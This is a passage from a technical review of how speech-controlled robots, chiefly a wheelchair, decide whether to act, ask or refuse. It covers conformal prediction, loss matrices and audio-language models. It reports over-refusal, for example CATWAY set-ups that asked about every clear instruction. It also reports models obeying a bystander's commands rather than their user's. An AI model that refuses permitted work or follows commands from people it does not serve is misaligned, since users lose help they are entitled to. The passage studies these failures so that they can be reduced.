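where V* is the value of the best policy and V′ the value that the robot achieves. For the wheelchair, let V* be 100, R_min −500, ξ 1, γ 0.95 and δ 0.01. The bound is about −1,600 points, far worse than staying put, which scores zero. It is so low because the proof assumes that a single failure could leave the robot losing 500 points at every later step. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that most real problems have no such trap, so the actual results should be much better. But the guarantee also takes the prior as given. If the designer's prior gives almost no weight to users like the one in the wheelchair, the bound offers that user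 little protection.

Bayes-risk selection also simplifies planning by assuming, like QMDP, that doubt will disappear after the next step. It applies this assumption only to doubt about the model, and still plans properly for doubt about what the user currently wants. The robot will therefore ask where the user wants to go, but it relies on policy queries to learn the user's preferences, and never chooses an ordinary question or movement for that purpose.

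The experiments used six standard planning problems with 2 to 26 states and a computer program as the expert. None involved speech. In the simplest, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen before it opens one, but it may mishear. The agents started without useful knowledge of the probabilities or rewards, and each learned for 5,000 steps. Agents that asked for advice generally kept their rewards fairly steady from the start and needed fewer queries over time. They finished ahead of passive learners by 60 points in the tiger problem and 125 in a grid of 25 squares, but in another problem the passive learner nearly caught up.

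A complete set of trials took one to several hours of computing, and performance sometimes dipped for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Rewards were the hardest part to learn, and learning them from advice alone began to become intractable for problems much larger than these. The agents performed well with 50 sampled models, but the theory required more than 3,000 for its full guarantee to apply.

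### Another wheelchair, with worse recognition

A separate project at McGill University worked on SmartWheeler, a powered wheelchair with laser sensors, a touch screen and a speech interface. In *Development and Validation of a Robust Speech Interface for Improved Human-Robot Interaction*, Atrash, Kaplow and colleagues (2009) asked seven healthy students to give commands in their own words for tasks from a standard wheelchair skills test, while the chair stood still. The speech recogniser's word error rate averaged 63.6%, partly because nobody had told the students which 61 words it could recognise.

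SmartWheeler's POMDP still picked the right task 67% of the time, after an average of 1.82 commands per task. Individual students' rates ranged from 29% to 95%. Its wrong choices were mostly very similar to the right ones, but similar commands can have opposite effects. In a preliminary test, the recogniser had misheard "descend the curb" as "ascend the curb". *On the Feasibility of Using a Standardized Test* (Pineau, West and colleagues, 2011) reports that the recordings from the seven students later supplied data for an improved interface.

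Atrash and Pineau (2009), in *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces*, used the same 263 phrases to learn penalties for general questions, appropriate specific questions and inappropriate specific questions. They took the rewards for right and wrong actions as known. They argue that a human operator is present during the wheelchair's training anyway and can easily say what it should do next. In the experiment, a POMDP with the reference numbers stood in for the operator. Whenever one of 20 sampled models chose the same action as the operator, the program shifted its estimates towards that model's rewards.

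The learned policies came to agree with the operator more often, but still on fewer than 16% of steps. Atrash and Pineau attribute the poor performance to the small amount of data. The result also shows that a single recommended action gives little information about three penalties, even when all the other numbers are known.

In a second study, Atrash and Pineau, in *A Bayesian Method for Learning POMDP Observation Parameters*, kept the rewards fixed and learned the recogniser's errors instead. This version had six movement commands and one question. They noticed that a learner could match its adviser fairly often just by repeating the most common action, which may be to ask for more information. It would then miss the rarer moment when the robot should finally move. They therefore multiplied each update by

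f(z) = 1 − (number of times the robot has heard z) / (number of all observations)

A phrase that makes up 90% of the observations gets a weight of 0.1, and one that makes up 1% gets 0.99.

The method matched the adviser's actions more often than a support vector machine did, a standard classifier that predicted each action from the last two or four exchanges. A typical policy asked again after "turn left", which the recogniser easily confused with "turn right", but obeyed "stop" at once because no other command sounded like it. Atrash and Pineau add that an explicit model can carry over to a new user. The recogniser's typical errors may stay much the same, but the robot has to learn the new user's preferences and choice of words.

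In both studies the simulated operator gave advice at every step, tens of thousands of times in each run, while Doshi and Roy's volunteers made at most 15 requests each. A robot that learns from its passenger has only about that much advice to learn from in a first session, and most of its protection then comes from its prior and from asking questions.

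## How do robots that plan with language models choose to act, ask or refuse?

Doshi and Roy's wheelchair chose among a few known destinations and kept a probability for each. A planner built on a language model turns any sentence into a list of steps. If someone says "he looks tired, can you help him?", a kitchen robot can infer that it should make coffee, although nobody programmed a response to that sentence. But the planner doesn't keep explicit probabilities for what the speaker might want, and a plan based on a misunderstanding can look as sensible as a correct one.

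A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, not to goals. The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so it falls as the plan gets longer. Ten pieces at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, even if the longer plan is better. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to measure the uncertainty of these planners.

### Planning as a multiple-choice question

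*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that avoids the problem of length by making the model choose a letter. The models it used are now obsolete, but later systems still build on the method. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The program then asks the model which option is right and records the probability the model gives each letter.

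These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of options large enough to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person to choose.

The method works like this:

1. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε.
2. The designer collects N example commands and marks the right option for each.
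3. For each example, the program subtracts the probability that the model gave to the right option from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
4. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
5. For a new command, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Take nine invented examples and a failure rate of 20%:

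| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.60 and the wheelchair keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.40. If the user says "go to the machine" and the model assigns 0.48 to the copy machine and 0.45 to the coffee machine, both stay in the set and the wheelchair asks which one the user means. If the user says "go to the copy machine" and that destination gets 0.90, the wheelchair goes there without asking.

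The guarantee holds if the new command comes from the same source as the nine examples. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. In eight of those places, the score is at most 0.60, so the set contains the right option at least 80% of the time.

This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model just leads to larger sets and more questions. With Google's PaLM 2, a robot in an office kitchen chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. GPT-3.5, which Ren and colleagues tested without the robot, was biased towards the letters D and E. It also chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, but asked for help in 86%.

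### What the guarantee leaves out

The kitchen robot finished only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. The text must also describe every relevant object, and the person must always answer correctly. Asking still helped a lot, since without it the robot chose a right plan in 62% of trials and finished 51% of the tasks.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible sets of examples, so an unusual set of nine could give a poor threshold. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so that the target rate would hold for 99% of such sets. Labelling 400 single-step examples took them about an hour and a half.

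The counting argument fails when new commands stop resembling the examples. Suppose the nine examples came from one resident, and a second resident phrases commands in ways that are harder for the model to interpret. For this person, the right option scores below 0.40 in 40% of cases. The robot still uses 0.40 as its threshold, so it drops the right option 40% of the time instead of 20%. The robot can't detect this because it doesn't check which options turned out to be right.

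Khan's word-by-word system shows how large this effect can be, although it corrects its probabilities differently. It rescales them with a single number to make them less overconfident or less overcautious, and commits to an object when the rescaled probability reaches 0.9. On new wording, 81% of its commitments were right when Khan fitted that number on unusual words the model had seen in training, compared with 92% when Khan fitted it on words the model had never seen. The first fit had looked better on familiar language, so a designer who tested only on familiar language would have picked the worse fit.

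### Telling unclear orders from impossible ones

Asking a clarifying question doesn't help much if the robot can't do what the user wants, however the command is interpreted. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates ambiguous commands from infeasible ones. The system first measures how much the planner's answers vary. It gives the language model the same command 15 times, each time with different worked examples in the prompt and the objects in a different order. If the command is clear, the answers should vary little.

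The paper shows three of these runs for the command "pick a block", with three blocks on the table. One run chose the yellow block, one the red and one the blue. The program converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distances between the vectors. The distances here are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, and their average, about 2.2, is the uncertainty score. If all the runs had chosen the red block, the score would be zero.

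The system treats a command as uncertain if its score exceeds that of 80% of known clear commands, so it will flag about a fifth of clear commands too. The distance measure is also a little risky for robots. Words that occur in similar sentences tend to get similar vectors, so a planner that switches between "left" and "right" may get a low uncertainty score although the two movements are opposite.

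For an uncertain command, the program sends the language model a description of the robot's type and abilities and prompts it to answer whether the robot can perform the task. If the answer contains "yes", the program classifies the command as ambiguous, and the model writes a question for the user. Otherwise the program classifies the command as infeasible. The request to help a tired man is clear for the cooking robot, infeasible for a cleaning robot and ambiguous for a massage robot.

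On a set of 5,222 commands, CLARA sorted 71% correctly into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. Asking the same model directly for the category got 53% right. In tests where a real robot had to hand over objects, CLARA classified 16 of 18 commands correctly. Its mistakes could look reasonable, as when it judged "Cook something delicious for me" to be clear and started preparing bacon.

*Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) replaces a single uncertainty score with separate signals for ambiguity, hallucination and semantic conflict. Neither this scheme nor CLARA's has a separate category for commands that are clear and feasible but dangerous.

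### Giving every mistake a price

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds that category. An instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a workshop that stocks three types of bolt. An instruction is unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone who isn't entitled to give it. The robot can execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and a loss matrix gives a penalty for each combination:

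| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers express a preference and don't come from measurements. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2 because a person who insists may persuade the robot to follow it. That figure could combine a penalty of 1 for the question with a 1 in 20 chance of the full penalty of 20.

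The robot chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, which extends the earlier rule for acting or asking to three actions. Suppose an instruction must be either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, with probability 1 − p. The expected losses are:

- execute: 20(1 − p)
- ask: p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p
- refuse: 4p

Executing is better than asking when

20 − 20p < 2 − p, so p > 18/19, or about 0.947

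Refusing is better than asking when

4p < 2 − p, so p < 2/5

Between 0.4 and 0.947 the robot asks. With all four conditions in play, the same comparison says that it should execute when

P(clear) > 5 P(ambiguous) + 2 P(infeasible) + 18 P(unsafe)

and refuse when

4 P(infeasible) + 5 P(unsafe) > 3

The decision to execute a command is very sensitive to small probabilities of danger. Suppose the wheelchair's user says "go down the ramp", and the probabilities are 0.90 for clear, 0.04 for ambiguous, 0.02 for infeasible and 0.04 for unsafe. The right-hand side of the rule for executing is 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.96, so the wheelchair asks. If two percentage points move from unsafe to clear, the sum falls to 0.60 and the wheelchair goes down the ramp.

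If an operator changes only the penalty for an unsafe action, setting it to 100, the threshold for executing rises from 18/19 to 98/99 and the threshold for refusing stays the same. The robot therefore asks more often but doesn't refuse more often.

### Why ten votes are not enough

To get its probabilities, CATWAY prompts the language model ten times to choose which of the four conditions applies and once to score ambiguity, infeasibility and risk between 0 and 1. It combines the answers with a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning measurements into probabilities. Derner fitted the regression on 432 labelled household instructions and left it unchanged for every test.

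The ten votes alone would be a poor guide because they hardly ever differ. Depending on the model, all ten agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions used for fitting. Even ten votes for "clear" can be wrong, so the program adds a small count, ν, to each of the four conditions, much like the starting counts that Doshi and Roy's wheelchair used. After ten votes for "clear", its probability is (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν), and each other condition gets ν / (10 + 4ν). The rule for executing then becomes

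10 + ν > (5 + 2 + 18)ν, so ν < 5/12, or about 0.417

If the fitted count is above 0.417, a robot that uses only the votes will ask about every instruction that all ten votes call clear. Derner tested small models from three families, each with and without a short reasoning step. Two of these six set-ups had counts above that threshold, at 0.447 and 0.562, and neither executed a single clear instruction in the tests. The graded scores prevent this because they still vary when the votes agree.

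### What CATWAY gained

Derner compared CATWAY with simpler ways of using the same models. The direct prompt asks the model to execute, ask or refuse. The cost-aware prompt also states the loss matrix. The unguarded agent writes a plan straight away, and its first step counts as its decision. There was also a rule based on conformal prediction, which worked from the ten votes. This is the average loss per instruction, over all six set-ups:

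| | Household | Two new robot domains | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Unguarded agent | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Direct prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

The new domains were an assembly cell with a robot arm and an indoor delivery robot. TRUST-NAV is a set of smart-home instructions that other researchers wrote. Every method had lower losses in the new domains, partly because the instructions there were easier.

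CATWAY beat the two prompts and the unguarded agent by a statistically significant margin in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 in the new domains and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. Outside the household, it was significantly better than the cost-aware prompt for only two of the six set-ups. If a designer's model reasons before it answers, stating the costs in the prompt may give most of the benefit with one model call instead of eleven.

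CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions with any model, refusing in 849 of the 852 decisions and asking in the other three. This is a good result but weak evidence of CATWAY's own contribution, because the models executed only one unsafe instruction with the direct prompt and four with the cost-aware prompt. The small models of late 2026 refuse hazardous written instructions far more often than the systems that Yin and colleagues tested in 2024, at least when the prompt lists the safety rules and offers refusal as an option. Some of the hazards come from SafeAgentBench, the benchmark that Yin and colleagues used.

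Caution also made the robot less useful. CATWAY executed 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the direct prompt.

Derner defined the 120 candidate versions of CATWAY after seeing test results, but chose among them using only the household instructions set aside for fitting. A script stood in for the person answering the robot's questions, and when the robot asked about an unsafe instruction, it replied "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." No real or simulated robot carried out the plans.

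### When the robot understands but can't do it

A robot arm can identify the right hole for a block and still be unable to put it there. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends KnowNo's method to cover this problem. The system samples ten possible movements from the robot's control program and uses a learned simulator to predict how each would end. A model that handles images and text describes each outcome, for example "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". A second model then picks the description that fits the instruction, or "none of the above".

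Conformal prediction again turns the answer into a set of options. If the set contains one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movement, and later learns from the correction.

The model that picks the description is often overconfident, so the system prompts it to consider what the user might have left unsaid. Suppose the instruction is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten sampled movements use the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favours the right-hand hole. The system instead first asks the model for the possible intentions and their probabilities, say 0.9 for a right-handed user and 0.1 for a left-handed one. For a left-handed user, the correct answer is "none of the above", so this option now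 gets 0.1. With a threshold of 0.08, it would stay in the set and the robot would ask.

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on a Franka robot arm that had to put a cup into a bin for clean or dirty dishes. They aimed for the right option in 85% of cases. Here are the results for 20 ambiguous instructions, such as "move the cup to a bin":

| | Right outcome | Wrong action | Justified request for help | Needless request |
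|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system without calibration | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Calibrated system that asks | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Calibrated system after retraining | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Calibration and asking questions cut the number of wrong actions from eight to two. Retraining then made the robot more useful, but wrong actions rose to four, an increase that could be chance with so few trials. The retrained robot succeeded 85% of the time across clear and ambiguous instructions combined, and did somewhat worse when it had to fit a block into a hole.

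The study measured the movements of a real arm, so it is stronger evidence than a test of written decisions. But the test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, which made the conditions as favourable to conformal prediction as possible. The researchers also assumed that the simulator's predictions and the descriptions of them were correct.

### How doubt about the words gets lost

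All these systems take the instruction as text and assume the words are correct. Suppose the recogniser gives "coffee machine" a probability of 0.55 and "copy machine" 0.45, and passes on only "go to the coffee machine". The chance that the user wants to go to the coffee machine is only about 0.55, but CLARA's 15 runs will all choose it, so its uncertainty score will be zero. KnowNo will probably find a single option. If CATWAY puts 0.98 on "clear" and 0.02 on "unsafe", it will execute the command, because 0.98 is above the threshold of 18/19.

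When robots that take spoken commands pass them to a planner, they can also lose information about how uncertain the transcription was. The arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, for example, sends the transcribed command to its planner, which works from that text.

Derner's loss matrix has no column for an instruction that is clear but misheard, though one would be easy to add. If executing a misheard instruction has a loss of 5, the same as executing an ambiguous one, and asking about it has a loss of 0, the robot should execute an instruction only when the probability that it heard the words correctly is above 5/6. At a probability of 0.55, it would ask. But the planner would need a calibrated probability from the recogniser to apply this rule.

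Conformal prediction could in principle also cover mishearings, if the designer used real transcripts as examples and marked what each speaker had wanted. This would work badly for fluent errors, because they leave the right option with almost no probability and the planner's scores don't distinguish them from correctly heard commands. Suppose fluent errors affect 10% of commands. If the designer allows 5% failures, the threshold has to fall almost to zero, and the robot asks about nearly everything. If the designer allows 20%, the errors fit within the allowance, and the robot acts on them without asking.

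Khan tested recognition errors, but only by simulating them in written instructions. When an error turned one description into another, such as "black" into "back", 5 to 7% of instructions led to the wrong object with every method tested. Khan notes that no listener could recover the right word in such cases. This is true if the listener has only the transcript, but the recogniser's n-best list might still include "black".

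### Giving the language model more than one transcript

Voice assistants used lists of possible transcripts before they had large language models. In *Improving Spoken Language Understanding By Exploiting ASR N-best Hypotheses*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2020) worked on Amazon's Alexa and combined several transcripts of the same speech to decide what the user wanted.

With a language model, the designer can put the recogniser's list of possible transcripts into the prompt. Dighe, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty*, did this at Apple, adding the recogniser's cost after each transcript (lower means likelier). The model, Vicuna, had to decide whether someone was talking to a voice assistant or to another person. Without extra training, it did worse with the list. It mistook 30% of remarks between people for commands when given only the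 top transcript, and 46% when given four. In one case it correctly picked the transcript with the lowest cost as the likeliest, but then took that cost as a sign that the recogniser wasn't confident.

After training on such lists, the model had a false-command rate of 4.7% with eight transcripts, compared with 8.3% with one, and it recognised slightly more of the real commands. Removing the costs raised the rate only to 4.9% in this test, so most of the useful information seems to be in which words differ between the transcripts, at least when the list is long.

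A more compact format marks the alternatives inside a single sentence, as in "how many total yards did denver game|gain?" *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* found a small gain on flight requests and also tried this format on spoken questions about a text. Given one worked example, GPT-3.5 answered 44.7% of these questions exactly right with the alternatives and 43.0% without them. Without the example, the alternatives made its answers slightly worse. They also led the model to wrong answers on some questions that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly. When more than about 70% of the words were wrong, the top transcript alone worked better.

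The best results came from leaving out every alternative with a probability below 0.3. For a robot, this could remove the word that matters. If the recogniser gives "turn the heater on" a probability of 0.72 and "turn the heater off" 0.28, the planner would receive only "turn the heater on".

Another option is to give the language model the speech recogniser's confidence score for each word. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) does this to correct transcripts of impaired speech. An ordinary correction model changed "cub bear teased his papa" to "cub bear asked his papa". The model with confidence scores kept "teased" because the word had a high score. This method protects unusual words that were recognised correctly, but it also protects wrong words with high scores.

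None of these language-model experiments involved a robot. *Language Bootstrapping* (2017), an older project, describes a robot that had learned which words go with which objects and actions. It used this knowledge to reorder a list of three transcripts to suit the objects in front of it, though the lists were simulated.

*SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the study in which a robot mistook "tomato" for "potato", comes closest to a full test with speech and a robot. Its method uses only the top transcript, but combines it with what the person is doing. A language model estimates how likely each goal is, given the transcript. If the most likely goal is probable enough, the robot accepts it. Otherwise, the robot multiplies each goal's probability by how well that goal explains the person's actions so far. Suppose "potato" gets 0.6 and "tomato" 0.4, but the person's actions are four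 times as likely if they want a tomato for a salad as if they want a potato. Multiplying by 1 and 4 gives 0.6 and 1.6, so "tomato" becomes the more likely goal, with a probability of 1.6/2.2, or about 0.73.

In a simulated home, the system found the right goal in 74% of trials with noisy, accented or mispronounced speech. A speech recogniser followed by a language model found it in 64%, and people found it in 80%. The researchers also demonstrated the system preparing breakfast on a real mobile robot. It always picks the most likely goal and never asks for clarification, so it was wrong in about a quarter of the simulated trials. If a misheard sentence is fluent, the resulting goal can also pass the initial check before the robot considers what the person is doing.

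No one appears to have published a test in which a language-model planner on a real robot used an n-best list or word confidences to decide whether to act. Derner's definition of ambiguity, under which an instruction is ambiguous if it has several acceptable readings that lead to different actions, suggests how a planner could do this. "Go to the coffee machine" and "go to the copy machine" are each clear, but a list that contains both is ambiguous, so the robot should ask. "Go to the copy machine" and "go to a copy machine" lead to the same place if there is only one copy machine, so the robot need not ask. The robot would have to plan for each transcript separately, and with CATWAY's eleven calls per decision, a list of three would take 33 calls.

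## Does it help if the model hears the audio itself?

A planner that receives only a transcript can't check it against the audio. An audio-language model takes the recording as input, along with any text, and answers or acts on it, so there is no separate transcription stage to introduce errors. The recording also contains information that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking, how far away they are and their tone of voice.

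### Robots that take speech directly

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction, usually typed, directly to robot movements. *VLAS* (2025) describes a model of this kind that accepts spoken instructions, and reports that speech input helps with tasks that require personal knowledge. For example, if someone says "bring me my cup", the robot might recognize from the voice whose cup to bring, which it couldn't do from the words alone.

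Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, adapted an existing vision-language-action model, π0.5, to speech. Their system uses the first half of Whisper, which turns a recording into 1,500 short frames. It then compresses the frames into 32 vectors and feeds these to the robot model in place of written words. The robot starts moving after 109 milliseconds, compared with 324 when Whisper first writes a transcript. But it completes fewer tasks, here in percent on two sets of simulated tasks:

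| | Transcript, then π0.5 | Speech directly | Speech directly, unfamiliar accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 95.6 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

With familiar voices, the direct version failed more than twice as often as the version with a transcript. The voices were synthetic, and Nan and colleagues report no test with background noise. Noise would also cause the recogniser to make more mistakes, so the comparison could come out differently in a noisy kitchen. The direct version saves about a fifth of a second, which is little compared with the seconds it takes to say a command. It also produces no n-best list or word scores that another component could check before the arm moves.

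### Whose command was it?

Access to the speaker's voice helps only if the model uses it. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tested this with 400 commands for a voice assistant. In one version of each recording, the user gives some context and then the command from close by. In the other, a second voice gives the same command from farther away, after a pause of 0.6 seconds. The assistant should carry out the user's command and ignore the one from the second voice.

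None of six audio-language models ignored more than 14% of the bystander's commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the user's commands but stayed silent for only 1% of the bystander's. Kimi-Audio ignored the most bystander commands, 14%, but chose the right tool for just 53% of the user's. Some models did much better with people who were thinking aloud or quoting someone. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent for 69% of those recordings but only 7% of the bystander's commands. When people think aloud or quote someone, their wording shows that they aren't giving an order, but only the sound shows that a command came from a bystander.

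Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, found a similar reliance on words. If one person asks "Should we order the new pasta?" and another says "No, let's just get the usual," current models often treat this as one person changing their mind. A robotic wheelchair with the same weakness could let a visitor redirect it by interrupting the user's request.

Training can teach a model to use the voice. After Zhang and colleagues trained one of the models on examples of both kinds, it ignored 73 of 80 bystander commands and still chose the right tool for every nearby command from the user. However, the bystanders in the training examples were always farther away. When a bystander spoke nearby, the trained model stayed silent only 35% of the time without a pause and 50% with one. Retraining with distance and pauses balanced raised these figures to 66% and 83%, though the model's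 sensitivity to distance still varied between simulated rooms. Visitors commonly stand beside the wheelchair, so a robot would need to ignore nearby bystanders far more reliably.

Models also speak when nobody has addressed them. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cut off recorded group conversations before anyone had asked the assistant for anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded anyway in 21.5% of cases, GPT Realtime 2.1 in 28.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%.

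### Noticing a missing word

To find out whether audio models notice that they have missed something, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pardon?*, removed the crucial word from spoken material and then asked a question about it. For example, a speaker's favourite food disappears under noise, and the question is what that food was. A model scored 1 if it pointed out the gap and asked for the missing information, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The table gives average scores on short conversational recordings, out of 100:

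| | Correct answers when the word was audible | Response to the missing word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 |

These models are old, but the difference between the columns is large. On longer and acoustically harder recordings, Gemini's score for handling missing words fell to 11.2. Asking the models to transcribe the speech first helped little. Removing more of the sound around the word helped most of them a lot, which suggests that they overlook small gaps. A single missing word is a small gap, even when that word determines the destination, as in "go to the copy machine."

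Even a model that answers anyway may assign its answer a low probability, which a robot could use as a sign of uncertainty. Grace and Wang (2026) tested this in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, using four open models and multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. If you pick one wrong and one right answer at random, the wrong one will have the lower probability about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Measuring the disagreement among ten sampled answers did slightly worse, at 71%, and asking the model whether the audio supported its answer reached only about 60%.

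*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) reported better results from this kind of self-check on general audio questions. For questions that had no answer or asked about sounds that weren't there, the best method depended on the model and the test. A robot's designer therefore can't assume that a method that works for one audio model will work for another.

When Grace and Wang removed the audio, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, but one standard measure of the models' uncertainty rose only from about 0.06 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' probabilities also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both studies measured how well the scores rank answers, but the cost-based threshold requires calibrated scores, which neither study tested for.

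A recogniser that explicitly measures its uncertainty can ask a more precise question. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) trained a detector for this uncertainty by running one recogniser on distant and close-up recordings of the same speech. Where the two transcripts differ, hearing the words again in better conditions would probably help. For each stretch of words, the system weighs the number of errors it expects to fix against a penalty for interrupting and a smaller one for each word the speaker has to repeat. With the wheelchair, it might say "I didn't catch what you said between 'the' and 'machine'." A language model then inserts the repeated word into that gap and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

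This cut word errors by up to 24%, assuming the speaker repeats the words under cleaner conditions. When set so that 70% of its warnings were right, the detector found 10% to 49% of the wrong word fragments, depending on the set of recordings. So even this system would miss many mishearings and not ask about them.

### A separate decision to act

Latif and colleagues conclude from results like these that audio agents have become "far better listeners than decision-makers". Unlike the dialogue managers of the 2000s, most current audio agents keep no explicit estimate of what the user wants. A language model maps audio directly to an action without representing how bad a mistake would be, and it has no explicit option to ask, wait or stay silent. Better recognition can't solve this by itself, because a perfectly recognised command may still have been meant for someone else.

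Xiong and colleagues' results support this view for the strongest models, which still made wrong decisions about who had said what, even with a clean transcript. The open models they tested failed mainly because they couldn't make out speech from several people.

Latif and colleagues propose that the language model should only suggest an action. A separate decision layer then chooses whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent, based on six inputs:

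- addressedness, as a probability
- speaker match, how well the voice fits an authorised user
- content confidence, how likely the words are to be right
- tool agreement, whether different recognisers or other tools return the same content
- completeness, whether the speaker seems to have finished
- the risk of the action

To calculate content confidence, each tool returns an answer with a confidence c and a validity v, which describes how well the tool works in the current conditions. The layer multiplies c by v to get a weight, then calculates each answer's share of the total weight. Suppose one recogniser returns "copy machine" with c = 0.9, but two people are talking at once and it handles overlapping voices badly, so v = 0.3 and the weight is 0.27. An audio-language model returns "coffee machine" with c = 0.6 and v = 0.9, for a weight of 0.54. The layer ranks "coffee machine" first,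 with a content confidence of 0.54 / 0.81, or about 0.67. Latif and colleagues point out that this number isn't a calibrated probability.

They tried several ways to turn the inputs into a decision. One uses fuzzy logic, in which an input can be partly low and partly high. Content confidence, for example, counts as fully low below 0.3, stops being low at 0.5, starts to be high at 0.6 and is fully high from 0.8. These are seven of the ten rules:

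| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| Addressedness is low | stay silent |
| Speaker match is low and the action isn't low-risk | stay silent |
| The utterance is incomplete | wait |
| All inputs except risk are high | act |
| Content confidence is medium, risk is low, and addressedness, speaker match and completeness are high | act |
| Content confidence is medium, and risk, addressedness and completeness are high | ask |
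| Content confidence is low and the utterance is complete | ask |

Each rule is as strong as its weakest condition, and the strongest rule determines the response. In a tie, silence takes priority, followed by asking, waiting and acting.

Latif and colleagues apply the rules to an example from *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026). A user wants to send a parcel to fifteen Oak Street, but the assistant hears "fifty". Under the rules, the agent waits while the user is talking. Afterwards, addressedness is 0.9 and speaker match is 0.85, but content confidence is only 0.55 because another voice overlapped the number. The order is hard to reverse, so the agent asks "fifteen or fifty?" The cost-based threshold gives the same decision, because the three probabilities multiply to about 0.42, below the 0.97 needed for an action this risky.

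### What the decision layer changed

In simulation, Latif and colleagues compared several policies on 200,000 proposed actions, 30% of which came from speech that wasn't meant for the agent. All figures are percentages:

| | Wrong actions | Side talk executed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 58.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Threshold on content confidence only | 14.0 | 34.6 | 65.5 |
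| Thresholds on content, speaker and addressedness | 1.4 | 1.2 | 58.9 |
| The same, but confirm every high-risk action | 0.8 | 0.7 | 65.6 |
| Fuzzy rules after automatic tuning | 1.1 | 0.2 | 62.0 |

Information about who was speaking to whom cut wrong actions to a tenth and also reduced the number of questions. The choice of algorithm mattered much less. Confirming every high-risk action scored best overall, slightly ahead of the tuned fuzzy rules, while the original handwritten fuzzy rules led to wrong actions 5.4% of the time. The researchers also simulated people who correct themselves partway through a risky request. When the robot acted immediately, it acted on the wrong words in 38.6% of these requests. Waiting for the end of the sentence before risky actions reduced this to 2.4% and added 0.44 seconds to the average delay.

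These results depend on how informative the researchers assumed each input to be. They therefore also used real recordings from smart glasses, with requests to an assistant and remarks to other people. The base model was Qwen2-Audio, an older open model. For addressedness, the researchers took the probability that it answered "yes" when asked whether the speech was directed at the assistant. The last column comes from Zhang and colleagues' bystander test. Again, all figures are percentages:

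| | Side talk executed | Valid requests served | Silent for a bystander's command |
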